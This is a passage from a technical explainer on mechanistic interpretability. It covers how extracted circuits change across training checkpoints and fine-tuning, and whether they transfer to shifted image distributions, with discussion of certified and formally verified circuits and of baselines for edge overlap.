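A circuit describes a network with one particular set of weights. Developers often change those weights by training a model further after its release or fine-tuning it for a special task, so a circuit found in an earlier version may no longer be accurate. Researchers study these changes with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save at intervals during training.

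### The procedure

1. Choose one graph, metric, type of corruption and source of inputs, and keep them for every checkpoint.
2. Test the full network at each checkpoint, and leave out any checkpoint where it can't yet do the task.
3. Extract at least three circuits at each remaining checkpoint, each from a fresh sample of inputs.
4. Measure the overlap between circuits from the same checkpoint, from neighbouring checkpoints, and from each checkpoint and the last one.
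5. Run each earlier network with only the final circuit's edges clean, and compare the result with that network's own full performance. Then run the earlier circuits' edges in the final network.

Step 5 transfers only a list of edges, and the earlier network keeps its own weights. The test therefore shows whether the edges that are enough at the end of training were already enough at that earlier point. The result helps interpret the overlap.

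| Overlap with the final circuit | Final edges work in the earlier network | Final edges fail in the earlier network |
|---|---|---|
| About as high as between repeated extractions | The circuit has hardly changed | The few edges that differ are essential |
| Clearly lower | The edges differ but are interchangeable | The earlier network relied on other connections |

### What can look like a change

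A top-k search returns $k$ edges even when the network can't do the task and so has no circuit for it. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studied subject–verb agreement in Pythia models. At steps 256 and 512 of 143,000, the models preferred a singular verb whether the subject was singular or plural. Normalised scores are also unstable at this stage. If the full network scores 0.02 on clean inputs and 0 on corrupted ones, a useless set of edges that happens to score 0.05 has a faithfulness of 2.5. Yao and colleagues left the earliest checkpoints out of their ranking of attention heads for this reason.

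A fixed threshold also becomes a smaller fraction of the logit difference as the logit difference grows during training. Suppose ACDC prunes an edge if doing so changes the logit difference by less than 0.05. That threshold is 10% of a logit difference of 0.5, but 1% of a logit difference of 5. The circuit would therefore grow even if every edge kept contributing the same fraction of the logit difference.

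If the number of edges is fixed, the circuit for a network that needs only a few will also include edges that hardly matter, and these change easily. Fixing the faithfulness avoids this but lets the circuit's size vary, and a difference in size alone lowers the Jaccard similarity. It helps to also report the share of the smaller circuit that lies inside the larger one.

Finally, two extractions from the same network differ, because samples vary and some edges are interchangeable. The overlap between checkpoints therefore means little unless we compare it with the overlap between repeated extractions at one checkpoint. Suppose every circuit has 200 edges, and two extractions at one checkpoint have a Jaccard overlap of 0.70, which means they share about 165 edges. Circuits from two different checkpoints have an overlap of 0.66, so they share about 159. That is only six fewer, and another extraction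 at the first checkpoint could easily differ by that much. An overlap of 0.30, or about 92 shared edges, would be much better evidence of change.

The baseline and the comparison both need fresh samples of inputs. A deterministic search that is repeated on the same checkpoint with the same inputs returns the same circuit, so the baseline is exactly 1 and every small difference between checkpoints looks like an effect of training. With fresh samples, the baseline can be as low as the 0.39 that Bayat Makou and colleagues found for copying in Pythia-1.4B.

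### Do the edges settle down?

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, extracted circuits from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. They used four tasks: IOI, subject–verb agreement, choosing "he" or "she", and choosing a later year. At each of 154 checkpoints per model, they scored the edges with EAP-IG and looked for the smallest circuit that reached 80% of the network's performance using at most 5% of the edges. They warn that circuits from early checkpoints, where the model does the task badly, are generally not meaningful.

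The edges became more similar to those of the final circuit during training, and the similarity stayed high near the end. The nodes followed the same trend but fluctuated more. Tigges and colleagues compared edges using weighted Jaccard similarity, so their values aren't comparable with plain counts of shared edges.

A circuit's overlap with the final circuit can rise through training even if the circuit keeps changing at the same rate. Suppose training replaces a tenth of the circuit's edges between each checkpoint and the next. The circuit ten checkpoints before the end shares 35% of its edges with the final one, a Jaccard similarity of 0.21. One checkpoint before the end, it shares 90%, a similarity of 0.82. The overlap between neighbouring checkpoints is a better measure of whether the circuit is settling down, because it rises only if change slows.

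Tigges and colleagues compared the nodes, but not the edges, of each circuit with those of earlier ones, giving recent checkpoints more weight. Larger models had more stable circuits, with fewer sudden changes. In the pronoun task, though, large changes occurred even late in training. Some of these changes may be due to circuit size, which fluctuated a lot in some models and tasks.

In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) measured plain edge overlap while four pretrained models learned new facts. They continued training GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5 on invented biographies, and extracted circuits for completing sentences such as "[name] lives in the city of". They also used EAP-IG but kept a fixed number of edges for each model, such as 8,000 of the 32,491 in GPT-2 Small and 50,000 of the 886,597 in Phi-1.5.

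The overlap with the final circuit rose quickly at first and then more slowly. If edges had been replaced at a steady rate, the overlap would have risen fastest at the end, so this is some evidence that the edges settled.

Ou and colleagues also measured how evenly importance is spread over the edges. They divided each edge's absolute score by the total, to get a share $P(e)$, and calculated the entropy

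$$H = -\sum_e P(e) \log P(e)$$

Four edges with equal shares have an entropy of 1.39. If one has a share of 0.85 and the others 0.05 each, the entropy falls to 0.59. In all four models, entropy fell quickly and then more slowly. The slowdown began at epoch 7 of 25 in GPT-2 Small, epoch 4 of 15 in GPT-2 Medium, and epoch 1 in the other two. An epoch is one pass through the training text. Ou and colleagues call the period before the slowdown the formation phase, in which the network establishes which connections matter. In the optimisation phase that follows, the connections change little and the network gets better at using them.

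The formation phase may partly reflect extracting circuits before the models could do the task. At the start, the models had never seen the invented facts, so the first circuits can't be circuits for recalling them. The overlap with the final circuit should rise, and the scores should concentrate on fewer edges, simply because the task becomes possible. Neither the study nor Tigges and colleagues give a repeat-extraction baseline for their curves.

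### Running one checkpoint's edges in another

Ou and colleagues also ran the test in step 5 on GPT-2 Small. They took the lists of edges from the first checkpoint, the checkpoints just before and after the turning point, and the last checkpoint. They then ran each list in the networks from every stage of training and measured how often the right answer was among the top ten tokens.

None of the four lists improved during the formation phase. All of them improved during the optimisation phase, but the two later lists ended up scoring 54% higher on average than the two earlier ones. This is better evidence that the circuit changed than overlap alone, because it shows that the difference in edges affects performance.

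The result also shows that a fixed list of edges can perform better as training continues. The list from the first checkpoint did so, even though it came from a network that didn't know the facts. Training therefore changed what the connections carried as well as which connections mattered. The final list did no better in the early networks than it had at the start, so having the right edges wasn't enough.

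However, these scores are absolute, so they depend on both the quality of the circuit and the ability of the full network. Suppose the final edges get 10% right in an early network and 60% in the last one. If the full networks get 12% and 75%, the edges recover about four-fifths of performance in both, and the circuit was already in place in the early network. Dividing each score by the full network's score would distinguish a better circuit from a better network. A random set of equally many edges would also be a useful control, since 8,000 edges are a quarter of GPT-2 Small's graph.

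### Early heads that later disappear

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, studied attention heads instead of edges in three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The task was to copy a pattern of random tokens, which is what induction heads do. At each of eight to ten checkpoints per model, Xu counted a head as part of the circuit if it gave at least 50 times as much attention to the correct position as to others.

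About two-thirds of the heads in the final circuit had appeared after 0.3% to 2% of training. This seems to conflict with the finding that the first circuit to appear in each model had an overlap of only 0.29 to 0.33 with the final one.

The figures are compatible because they measure different things. The two-thirds figure is recall, the share of the final heads that are already present. Early heads that later drop out don't affect recall, but they lower the Jaccard similarity. Xu's numbers for Pythia fit this explanation. After about 6 billion tokens, the circuit seems to have had five heads, including two of the final three, so recall is 2/3. The early and final circuits contain six different heads and share two, so the Jaccard similarity is 2/6, or 0.33.

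In OLMo, no head dropped out, so the difference is mostly in when the heads appeared. By Xu's recall figures, one of the three final heads was present after 2 billion tokens and two after 10 billion. An overlap of 0.33 fits the earlier date, although Xu writes that the copying ability appeared at about 10 billion tokens. With so few heads, adding or removing one changes the overlap considerably. Xu also reports that the overlap varies from 0.2 to 0.5 as the cut-off moves from 30 to 100 times the baseline attention.

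Someone looking for a final circuit can therefore start with an early checkpoint, which will probably contain much of that circuit but also heads that will later stop mattering.

Xu then switched off the heads that had left the circuit, to check whether the network still used them. In Pythia, switching them off lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed but had no harmful effect at the end of training. By then, these heads had become attention sinks, which attend mainly to the first token whatever the text contains.

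In OLMoE, some of the heads that had dropped out still mattered. Early in training, one head's attention to the token that should be copied was 156 times the baseline. By the end it was no higher than the baseline, but switching the head off still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, which is most of the final 4–5% on this artificial task. The head now attended instead to the earlier occurrence of the current token, which the network needs to find before it can copy what came next.

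The head was therefore still part of the mechanism after it dropped out of Xu's circuit. A search based on interventions would probably have kept it, though perhaps with different edges. Xu also measured attention scores for randomly chosen positions, and their 99th percentile stayed between about 1.5 and 2.1 at five Pythia checkpoints. This supports using one cut-off throughout training, but it doesn't show how much the list of heads would vary with a new sample of inputs. Xu also studied only one training run per model, so which heads entered and left the circuit may be accidental.

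### Neurons that change their route

Yao and colleagues followed agreement in Pythia-1b and ten training runs of Pythia-410m. They traced which heads the important neurons acted through but, like Xu, didn't search over all edges. Between step 2,000 and the end of training, Pythia-1b's accuracy went from 99.0% to 94.8%, while the mechanism changed almost completely.

The table shows how many neurons at the subject noun Yao and colleagues needed to control at least half of the model's preference for the right verb. The other columns give the effect of single heads, which they measured both by replacing the head's output with its average and by swapping in its output from a sentence with the opposite grammatical number. The table gives the lower of the two results.

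| Training step | Neurons needed | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The shift from layer 15 to layer 13 is too large and steady to be sampling noise. The changes in the number of neurons after step 18,000 are less certain, partly because Yao and colleagues tested only powers of two and estimated the values in between.

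Most of the neurons stayed the same while the heads changed. All 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 were already among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the final set. To find which heads carried these neurons' effects, Yao and colleagues changed a neuron's activation, then repeated the change while keeping what one head carried from that position to the verb at its original value. The part of the effect that disappeared the second time must have passed through that head. Early in training, the neurons acted mainly through head 7 in layer 15. Later they acted through both that head and head 7 in layer 13, and by the end mostly through the one in layer 13.

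The same neurons were feeding a different head, a change in edges that a list of neurons would not show. From that list alone, the circuit would appear largely stable from step 8,000 onwards.

Such changes were common across the ten runs of Pythia-410m but didn't follow a fixed path. The most important head changed in six runs, and the top three heads changed in all ten. In one run, the training loss jumped late in training, and none of the 12 neurons in the set at step 50,000 was among the 30 in the final set, although Yao and colleagues report no setback in agreement. A steady score on a task is therefore poor evidence that the circuit behind it has stayed the same.

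### Does the algorithm stay while the parts change?

Tigges and colleagues argue that it does, and tested the claim on IOI. They describe three steps in Pythia-160M. First, induction heads detect that one of the names has occurred before. S-inhibition heads then pass on which name was repeated. Finally, name-mover heads attend to the other name and copy it, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one.

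They worked out this description from the fully trained model and then tested each step at earlier checkpoints. The score for a step is the effect of the heads that perform it, divided by the effect of all heads that could contribute. For example, if patching the S-inhibition heads lowers the logit difference by 1.2 through the name movers, and the effects of all earlier heads add up to 2, the score is 60%.

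The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the step that produces the answer. They didn't shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles. For instance, one head in layer 4 of Pythia-160M became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion, when other heads took over. The same held in models up to 2.8 billion parameters, apart from small differences such as an extra type of head.

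This test could have failed, because the scores would have fallen if heads of an unknown type had taken over a step. But Tigges and colleagues began measuring only when every type of head had appeared in the circuit, so they can't rule out a different algorithm before that. The requirement for the step that detects the repeated name is loose, because any head with above-average scores for finding repetitions could count. A score of 50% also leaves room for a second mechanism alongside the first.

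To test whether the scores are sensitive enough, one could use a network whose algorithm is known to change. Bayat Makou and colleagues' small transformers learned one rule for copying and another for recalling memorised answers. One could train such a network on one rule and then on the other, with prompts that fit both, and check that the scores for the old rule fall at the switch.

Another test uses inputs on which two algorithms give different answers. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a network would answer "Mary" whether it picks the name that occurs only once or simply repeats the second name. If the prompt starts "When Mary and John" instead, the first rule still gives "Mary" but the second gives "John". Running both kinds of prompt at every checkpoint would show whether an early network followed a simpler rule. Results for the two kinds should be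 reported separately, because an average could hide the difference.

Whether a model keeps the same algorithm through training may depend on how much detail the description includes. For agreement in Pythia-1b, one could say that neurons at the subject encode its number, a head carries this to the position before the verb, and later neurons determine the verb's form. That description held throughout training. But the heads in layer 15 read the number almost entirely from the subject, whereas the head in layer 13 came to read it partly from the preposition as well, so some of the information now took an extra step. Whether this is the same algorithm depends on the definition, so researchers should write down the steps, and what would count as a different algorithm, before they look at other checkpoints.

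Edge overlap can't settle the question in either direction, so the claim needs tests of what each step does, repeated at each checkpoint.

### Further training and fine-tuning

After GPT-2 Small had learned one set of invented biographies, Ou and colleagues trained it on new ones for ten more epochs. They report that more than 60% of the edges in its circuits changed. Mixing some of the old text into the new training data reduced forgetting.

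The size of this change is hard to judge. If 60% of the 8,000 edges were new, the old and new circuits would share 3,200 edges, a Jaccard similarity of 0.25. Two random circuits of that size would have a similarity of about 0.14, so the overlap would be little more than chance. But Ou and colleagues plot Jaccard similarity, and may have based the 60% figure on a fall in similarity to below 0.4. At 0.4, the circuits would still share 57% of their edges. It is also unclear how much two extractions from the same checkpoint would have differed.

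The experiment is a good proxy for what fine-tuning might do, but the model continued to predict the next word in ordinary text, whereas fine-tuning often uses examples of a particular task or style of answer. Tigges and colleagues also studied only pre-training, and say that studying it may give some insight into later changes. They cite work by Prakash and colleagues (2024) on circuits in fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters, whose title states that fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms.

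One could test that idea with edges by extracting several circuits before and after fine-tuning, then running the old edges in the fine-tuned network. If the old edges still recover most of that network's performance, fine-tuning has mainly strengthened an existing circuit. If they fail while the new circuit works, fine-tuning has brought other connections into use. One should also train a second copy of the model for the same number of extra steps on its original data. Circuits can change during ordinary training too, so without this control one might attribute all of the change to the new task.

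### Following a zebra circuit through training

One could also run Vi-CD on the checkpoints of a vision transformer, but some of its steps would need adjusting.

The first requirement is a ViT-B with saved checkpoints. The checkpoints should be closer together at the start, since the language models learned simple tasks in the first few per cent of training. Several training runs would be better than one, given how much the ten Pythia runs differed.

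Choosing the images is harder, because Vi-CD uses ones that the network classifies correctly, and an early checkpoint may recognise only the easiest zebras. If each checkpoint is searched with its own correct images, a change in the circuit may come from the different images rather than from training. Using only images that every checkpoint gets right avoids this, but limits the results to easy zebras. A reasonable compromise is to start at the first checkpoint that recognises most zebras, use the images that every checkpoint from then on gets right, and repeat the search with harder images on the later checkpoints alone.

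The inpainted copies also need testing at each checkpoint, because an early network might rely on the savannah and still classify the image as "zebra" after the animal has been removed. The clean and corrupted runs would then hardly differ, and the search would return very few edges. As the network learned to use the animal instead, the circuit would seem to form only then, although the network could already classify zebra images by their background.

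The pruning threshold should scale with the network's logits, for example as a fixed fraction of the difference between the clean and corrupted zebra logits. Repeating the analysis with circuits of equal size would also show whether the conclusions depend on the choice of threshold.

The amount of computation is manageable. Ten checkpoints, ten classes and three samples make 300 searches, each with 2,041 forward passes on 128 photographs. That is about 78 million images, or roughly 60 passes through ImageNet's training set, without the backward passes, which take more computation than forward ones. Trying several thresholds would multiply the total.

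A study like this could also test whether circuits become more specific. If a network learns to recognise dogs before it can distinguish breeds, the circuits for the two corgi breeds should at first overlap almost as much as circuits found by repeated searches for one breed, but less later in training. Running each corgi circuit on photographs of the other breed would show whether the new edges distinguish the two.

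## Testing a circuit on images from a different distribution

A network's weights stay fixed after training, but the images it receives may change. Someone who found a zebra circuit using ordinary photographs may want to know whether the circuit also explains what the network does with pencil drawings or photographs taken in fog.

A transfer test checks whether the original edges are still enough by running the network on the new images with only those edges clean. Re-discovery repeats the search on the new images and compares the two lists of edges to see whether the search still chooses the same ones. The copying circuits found by Bayat Makou and colleagues shared few edges but worked on each other's inputs, so a low overlap after re-discovery doesn't mean that transfer would fail.

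Both tests need corrupted copies of the new images, such as the same drawing of a zebra with the zebra erased. If the removed edges carried values from inpainted photographs instead, the network would be processing a mixture of drawing and photograph, which could cause a failure by itself.

### Is it the circuit that fails, or the network?

A circuit's accuracy on new images is hard to interpret without the full network's accuracy on the same images. Suppose the full network recognises 95% of zebra photographs and the circuit recognises 90%. The table shows three possible results for drawings of zebras.

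| Full network | Circuit | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38% | The network does badly on drawings, and the circuit reproduces this |
| 90% | 38% | The network uses edges for drawings that the circuit lacks |
| 40% | 90% | The circuit no longer behaves like the network |

The circuit scores 38% in the first two rows, but it fails only in the second. The third row looks like a success if you report only the circuit's accuracy.

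A circuit can have the same accuracy as the full network and still give different answers. If each gets 40 of 100 drawings right, they could be right about entirely different drawings and agree on at most 20. A better measure is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the network, including when the network is wrong. Vi-CD uses only photographs that the full network classifies correctly. Applying that rule to drawings would leave out the network's mistakes, which are often the reason for testing on drawings.

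### Certified Circuits: repeat the search and count votes

The most extensive transfer results for vision circuits come from Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*. They argue that if a circuit changes when one swaps a few photographs of the same class, it can't be expected to work on a different kind of image. Their method looks for components that don't depend on the choice of photographs:

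1. Take a set of images of one class and delete each image with probability $p_{\text{del}}$.
2. Run a circuit search on the images that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears in the circuit.
4. Include a component if its share of the votes is above a threshold $\tau$, and exclude it if the share of votes against it is above $\tau$. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves the component out of the circuit.

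They use $\tau = 0.95$ and require 99.9% confidence that the true share is above it, so a component needs about 970 of the 1,000 votes.

The method can use any circuit search. For images, Anani and colleagues mostly studied ResNets, a family of convolutional networks. They built circuits from channels, each of which responds to one kind of pattern across the image. The search scores each channel by its relevance to the class and keeps the highest-scoring fraction in each of four blocks. To test a circuit, they set all other channels to zero, so they need no corrupted images.

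### What the certified radius means

The number of changes to the image set that a decision can withstand is its certified radius:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

A change means adding, removing or replacing one image. The brackets mean rounding down. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$, the formula gives log 0.55 / log 0.9 = 5.67, so the radius is 5.

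The formula follows from the random deletions. Suppose two sets of images differ by five changes. With probability $0.9^5$, or 0.59, the deletions remove every image involved, and the search then runs on the same images for both sets. So a component's share of the votes can differ by at most 41 percentage points between the two sets. A component with 95% of the votes keeps at least 54%, which is still a majority. Six changes could reduce its share to 48%.

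The preprint of March 2026 is inconsistent about whether the radius itself is covered. According to its introduction, $r = 5$ protects against up to five changes, but its theorem covers only distances strictly below $r$. The argument above supports the introduction, and the latest version of the theorem includes distances equal to $r$. The difference matters for the main vision experiments, which use $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$ and so have a radius of 1. Under the strict version, that radius would not protect against even one change.

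The preprint's proof also establishes less than its theorem states. It shows that a certified decision won't reverse, but not that the certified circuit will stay the same. If a component falls from 95% of runs to 54%, most runs still include it, but someone who repeated the whole procedure on the changed set would abstain on that component and leave it out.

A larger radius requires more images. A radius of 59 needs a deletion probability of about 0.99, so each search gets only about 10 of 1,000 images. With 50 images per class, certified circuits with radii of 11 and 59 did noticeably worse than those with smaller ones, but with 1,000 images, a radius of 59 gave better circuits than the ordinary search on all five test sets.

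But 59 changes affect only 6% of 1,000 images, whereas a switch from photographs to drawings replaces all of them. The guarantee also covers only which components the search selects, so how well they perform on a new kind of image has to be measured.

### Accuracy under four kinds of shift

Anani and colleagues found circuits for 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on four other datasets without searching again. The table shows their results for ResNet-101 with relevance scores. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, gives the largest possible share of images on which the certified circuit and the full network give the same answer.

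| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 83% |
| OOD-CV: objects in new contexts | 20% | 73% | 93% | 27% |
| ImageNet-A: natural photographs that mislead classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% | 13% |
| ImageNet-O: objects from unknown classes | 81% | 93% | 98% | 83% |
| ImageNet-C: defocus blur | 57% | 72% | 92% | 65% |

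The certified circuits are also smaller, with 27–42% of the channels against 40–70% for the ordinary ones. Averaging over many searches explains part of the improvement, because a circuit made of every channel with more than half the votes also did better than the ordinary circuit. The 95% threshold improved the results further.

The preprint's headline gain of "up to 91%" is a relative increase on ImageNet-A, where certification raised accuracy from 19% to 37% when the search scored channels by activation instead of relevance. The headline gain in the latest version is 56%, which is the relative increase from 60% to 94% in the table.

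All these accuracies are for the circuit size that worked best on each dataset. Someone with unlabelled images from a new source couldn't choose the size this way, so the figures probably overstate how well a circuit chosen in advance would transfer.

The accuracy gains are much smaller for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. In the curves Anani and colleagues report, the best accuracies of certified and ordinary circuits differ by at most about two percentage points on every dataset. The largest gains are again on ImageNet-A and OOD-CV, where the certified circuits are also substantially smaller. The large gains in accuracy may therefore be specific to ResNets.

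### Why do the circuits beat the network?

On ImageNet-A, the full network classifies 7% of images correctly, and its certified circuits classify 94% correctly. Anani and colleagues conclude that the circuits capture class features that hold across different kinds of images. But the circuits and the network can agree on at most 13% of these images, so the circuits don't explain how the network classifies them.

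The circuits may do well only because they leave out the evidence for other classes. Anani and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy in larger circuits to competing features. A circuit that leaves out this evidence could fail in the same way as the earlier zebra circuit that lacked the plain-coat edge.

To check that the circuits are specific to their class, the preprint also reports their accuracy on images of other classes. On ImageNet, the certified circuits classified 1% of these images correctly, compared with 67% for ordinary circuits and 83% for the full network. Anani and colleagues interpret the low figure as a sign of specificity. However, a circuit that predicts "zebra" for every image would score 100% on zebras and 0% on everything else, which is close to the certified circuits' 96% and 1% in the same version of the preprint. Neither accuracy figure shows how often a zebra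 circuit predicts "zebra" for images of other classes.

ImageNet-O makes this concern more serious. Its pictures show objects that belong to none of the network's classes, so no available answer is right, and the paper doesn't explain what counts as correct for them. If a circuit is counted as correct whenever it outputs its own class, the certified circuits gave that class to 98% of pictures that don't show it.

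Counting false "zebra" outputs, as suggested earlier for Vi-CD, would also show whether the ResNet circuits recognise their class. Without that count, the ResNet results are good evidence that the circuits still output their own class when the images change, but weak evidence that they recognise it.

### Searching again after a shift

Anani and colleagues also tested re-discovery by searching again on each shifted dataset and measuring the Jaccard similarity between the old and new sets of channels. Certified circuits usually had a higher median similarity than ordinary ones, and their similarity varied less between classes. On ImageNet-O, the results varied widely for both.

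Chance overlap is unlikely to explain the advantage, because certified circuits are smaller and two small circuits overlap less by chance. But the search could be choosing channels that are active for almost any image. Testing this would require comparing the zebra circuit from photographs with both the zebra circuit and the church circuit from the shifted images. If both overlaps were equally high, the shared channels would have little to do with zebras.

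As with checkpoints, the overlap needs a baseline from repeated searches, here on unshifted images. Anani and colleagues ran certification on ImageNet 40 times with different random seeds and found an average overlap of 0.97. If only the deletions differed between runs, this doesn't show how much the circuit would vary with new photographs. Judging by Vi-CD's repeated searches, sampling alone could explain an overlap of 0.65 between edge circuits for sharp and foggy images of zebras.

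Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, tested re-discovery with edges in language models. Sun scores every edge by the average rise in loss from removing it, rather than choosing which edges to keep. These scores together form a "soft circuit". To compare two kinds of input, Sun ranks the edges by score for each kind and calculates the correlation between the rankings.

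One experiment studied addition in Gemma-2-2b, whose graph has over 79,000 edges. The two numbers had one to eight digits each, giving 64 types of problem. Sun grouped types whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6, which produced about five families. Problems with a longer first number were in a different family from those with a longer second number, although swapping the numbers doesn't change the sum. In some cases, the swap also changed the model's accuracy by more than 20%.

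A different circuit may be appropriate if the new inputs require a different computation. Sun tested Phi-1.5 on logical expressions with and without parentheses. When "not" was the only operator, parentheses couldn't change the answer, but adding them changed the edge rankings significantly and reduced performance by 40%. When the expressions also contained "and", parentheses could change the answer. Adding them changed the rankings again, but performance remained stable. Similarly, a network that can't detect stripes in a blurred photograph may reasonably rely more on the animal's outline.

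These comparisons have some weaknesses. With 79,000 edges, the correlation depends mostly on the ranking of edges that hardly matter. Sun also took the corrupted inputs from the same type of problem as the clean ones, so two soft circuits may differ partly because their corrupted inputs differ. Finally, Sun didn't test whether the edges from one family work on another family's problems.

In another experiment, Sun split a set of sports questions into five random parts. The soft circuits for these parts were more alike when the models reasoned step by step before answering. Sun acknowledges that the parts come from the same distribution, so comparing them measures variation between samples. The addition experiment needs a baseline of this kind.

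A circuit read directly from the network's weights would not depend on a sample. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) finds such circuits in vision transformers, using transcoders to find features, and uses the circuits to look for misleading cues. Tests on foggy photographs are still needed to show whether such a circuit explains the network's behaviour on them.

### Guarantees for a fixed circuit

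Anani and colleagues certify that a search would make the same decisions on slightly different sets of images. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead keep the circuit fixed and certify that it behaves like the network on slightly different inputs. Around each image $x$, they define a region of all images within a small distance $\epsilon$. The circuit passes if every image $z$ in the region satisfies

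$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta$$

Here $f_C$ is the circuit's output with the removed components held at fixed values, $f_G$ is the full network's output, and $\delta$ is the tolerance. The circuit has to match the network's output even when that output is wrong, so it can't pass just by being more accurate than the network.

A region contains infinitely many images, so testing a sample can't prove that the circuit passes. Hadad and colleagues combine the circuit and the full network into one larger network that feeds both the same input. They use a verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's outputs, to bound the difference between the circuit's outputs and the full network's. The search deletes components one at a time, as ACDC does, but only if the remaining circuit still passes.

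The table compares these circuits with ones from the same search using ordinary tests on sampled inputs. All the certified circuits pass by design.

| Dataset | Ordinary circuits that pass | Components, ordinary | Components, certified | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
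| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

A few extra components can greatly affect how reliably a circuit matches the network. An ordinary search took less than a second.

Hadad and colleagues also certified circuits against changes in the values of the removed components. Circuits found with zeros or average values passed this test in only 33–63% of cases. A circuit can therefore fail on new images because the edges outside it carry different values, even if the edges inside it work as before.

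They also show how a search that deletes one component at a time can leave unnecessary ones. Suppose a network should output $x_2$, and its circuit has three components that output $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$. An exclusive-or combines them, so the two copies of $x_1$ cancel out. Removing either copy breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves a circuit that works. This can't happen if adding components never turns a passing circuit into a failing one. Hadad and colleagues prove that certifying inputs and removed values together guarantees this property, under certain conditions on the two regions. Accuracy alone doesn't guarantee it, since Anani and colleagues' circuits became less accurate once they grew past a certain size.

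The method has so far worked only on small networks, with neurons or convolutional filters as components. Its regions are also tiny, and a drawing of a zebra is much further than $\epsilon$ from a photograph of one. But the definition allows other continuous regions, such as all the blends of a photograph and its blurred copy, which would cover a range of blur.

### What certifying edges would take

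In the ResNet experiments, Anani and colleagues certified channels and then included every connection between the certified ones, so the result doesn't show which connections matter. In the latest version of the paper, they also certify edges, using EAP-IG on GPT-2 small. On IOI and a task that involves choosing a later year, certified and ordinary circuits both reached 100% accuracy, even on altered prompts, but the certified circuits needed 2–10 times fewer edges. On a harder version of IOI, with question-and-answer detours added to the prompts, the certified circuit reached 91% and the ordinary one 85%, but the certified circuit kept about 30% of the edges.

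Certification works well with EAP-IG because EAP-IG scores are averages over input pairs. One can score each pair once, store the results and average a different subset for each vote. By storing relevance scores, Anani and colleagues cut the time for 1,000 ResNet searches from about 1,000 seconds to 2.4 seconds.

Vi-CD can't use this shortcut, because each decision depends on the edges it has already deleted. With 128 photographs and a deletion probability of 0.6, each search would use about 51 photographs. A thousand searches with 2,041 passes each would process about 104 million images for a single class, more than the 78 million estimated earlier for following ten classes through training.

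Interchangeable edges are a harder problem. If each of two such edges appears in half of the runs, certification with a 95% threshold would abstain on both and break the circuit. Keeping only the edges found in every search has the same weakness, and a 95% threshold is nearly as strict.

One solution would be to vote on groups of edges. The argument behind the radius applies to any yes-or-no question about the circuit, including whether it contains at least one of two edges. If every run keeps one or the other, "yes" gets 100% of the votes. Researchers would need to choose the groups before the vote, perhaps by removing edges separately and together in an earlier sample.

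### A transfer test for Vi-CD

Żukowska and colleagues leave robustness to shifted images for future work, and Anani and colleagues' edge-level results are for text. Vi-CD's circuits would suit an edge-level test on images, because ViT-B's graph is small and the clean and corrupted photographs already exist.

Blur would be the easiest shift to start with. Blurring a zebra photograph and its inpainted copy in the same way changes the image quality but keeps the same animal and background. New backgrounds could come next, since ForAug supplies objects and backgrounds separately. Drawings would be harder because they need their own corrupted copies, and an inpainting model trained on photographs may not fill them in convincingly.

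For each shift, one would run the full network, the zebra circuit and an equally large random set of edges on new images of zebras and other animals. The main measures would be how often the circuit agrees with the network and how often each classifies another animal as a zebra. A further run with no clean edges would show how often the corrupted images alone produce the answer "zebra".

If the circuit fails on blurred zebras that the full network recognises, searching for a circuit again on blurred photographs can show what is missing. One can then add the edges found only in the new circuit to the old one, and compare the result with adding the same number of random edges. If the new edges make the old circuit agree with the full network again on blurred photographs but make no difference on sharp ones, the network probably uses additional edges when the stripes are hard to see. If they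 help on both, the original circuit was probably incomplete, and the blur only made this easier to notice.

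## Predicting accuracy under distribution shift from circuits

A transfer test shows whether a circuit still explains a network on new images. People who use a network usually want to know whether it will still give the right answers, but they rarely have labels for the new images. For example, a hospital can run a classifier on its own tissue slides, but it can't calculate the classifier's accuracy until pathologists have labelled them.

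*Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem into choosing among several models before deployment and noticing when the chosen model's accuracy falls after deployment. Both tasks need a proxy, a number that rises and falls with accuracy and can be calculated without labels for the new images. Researchers usually judge a proxy by its rank correlation with true accuracy, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

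### Proxies that ignore the circuit

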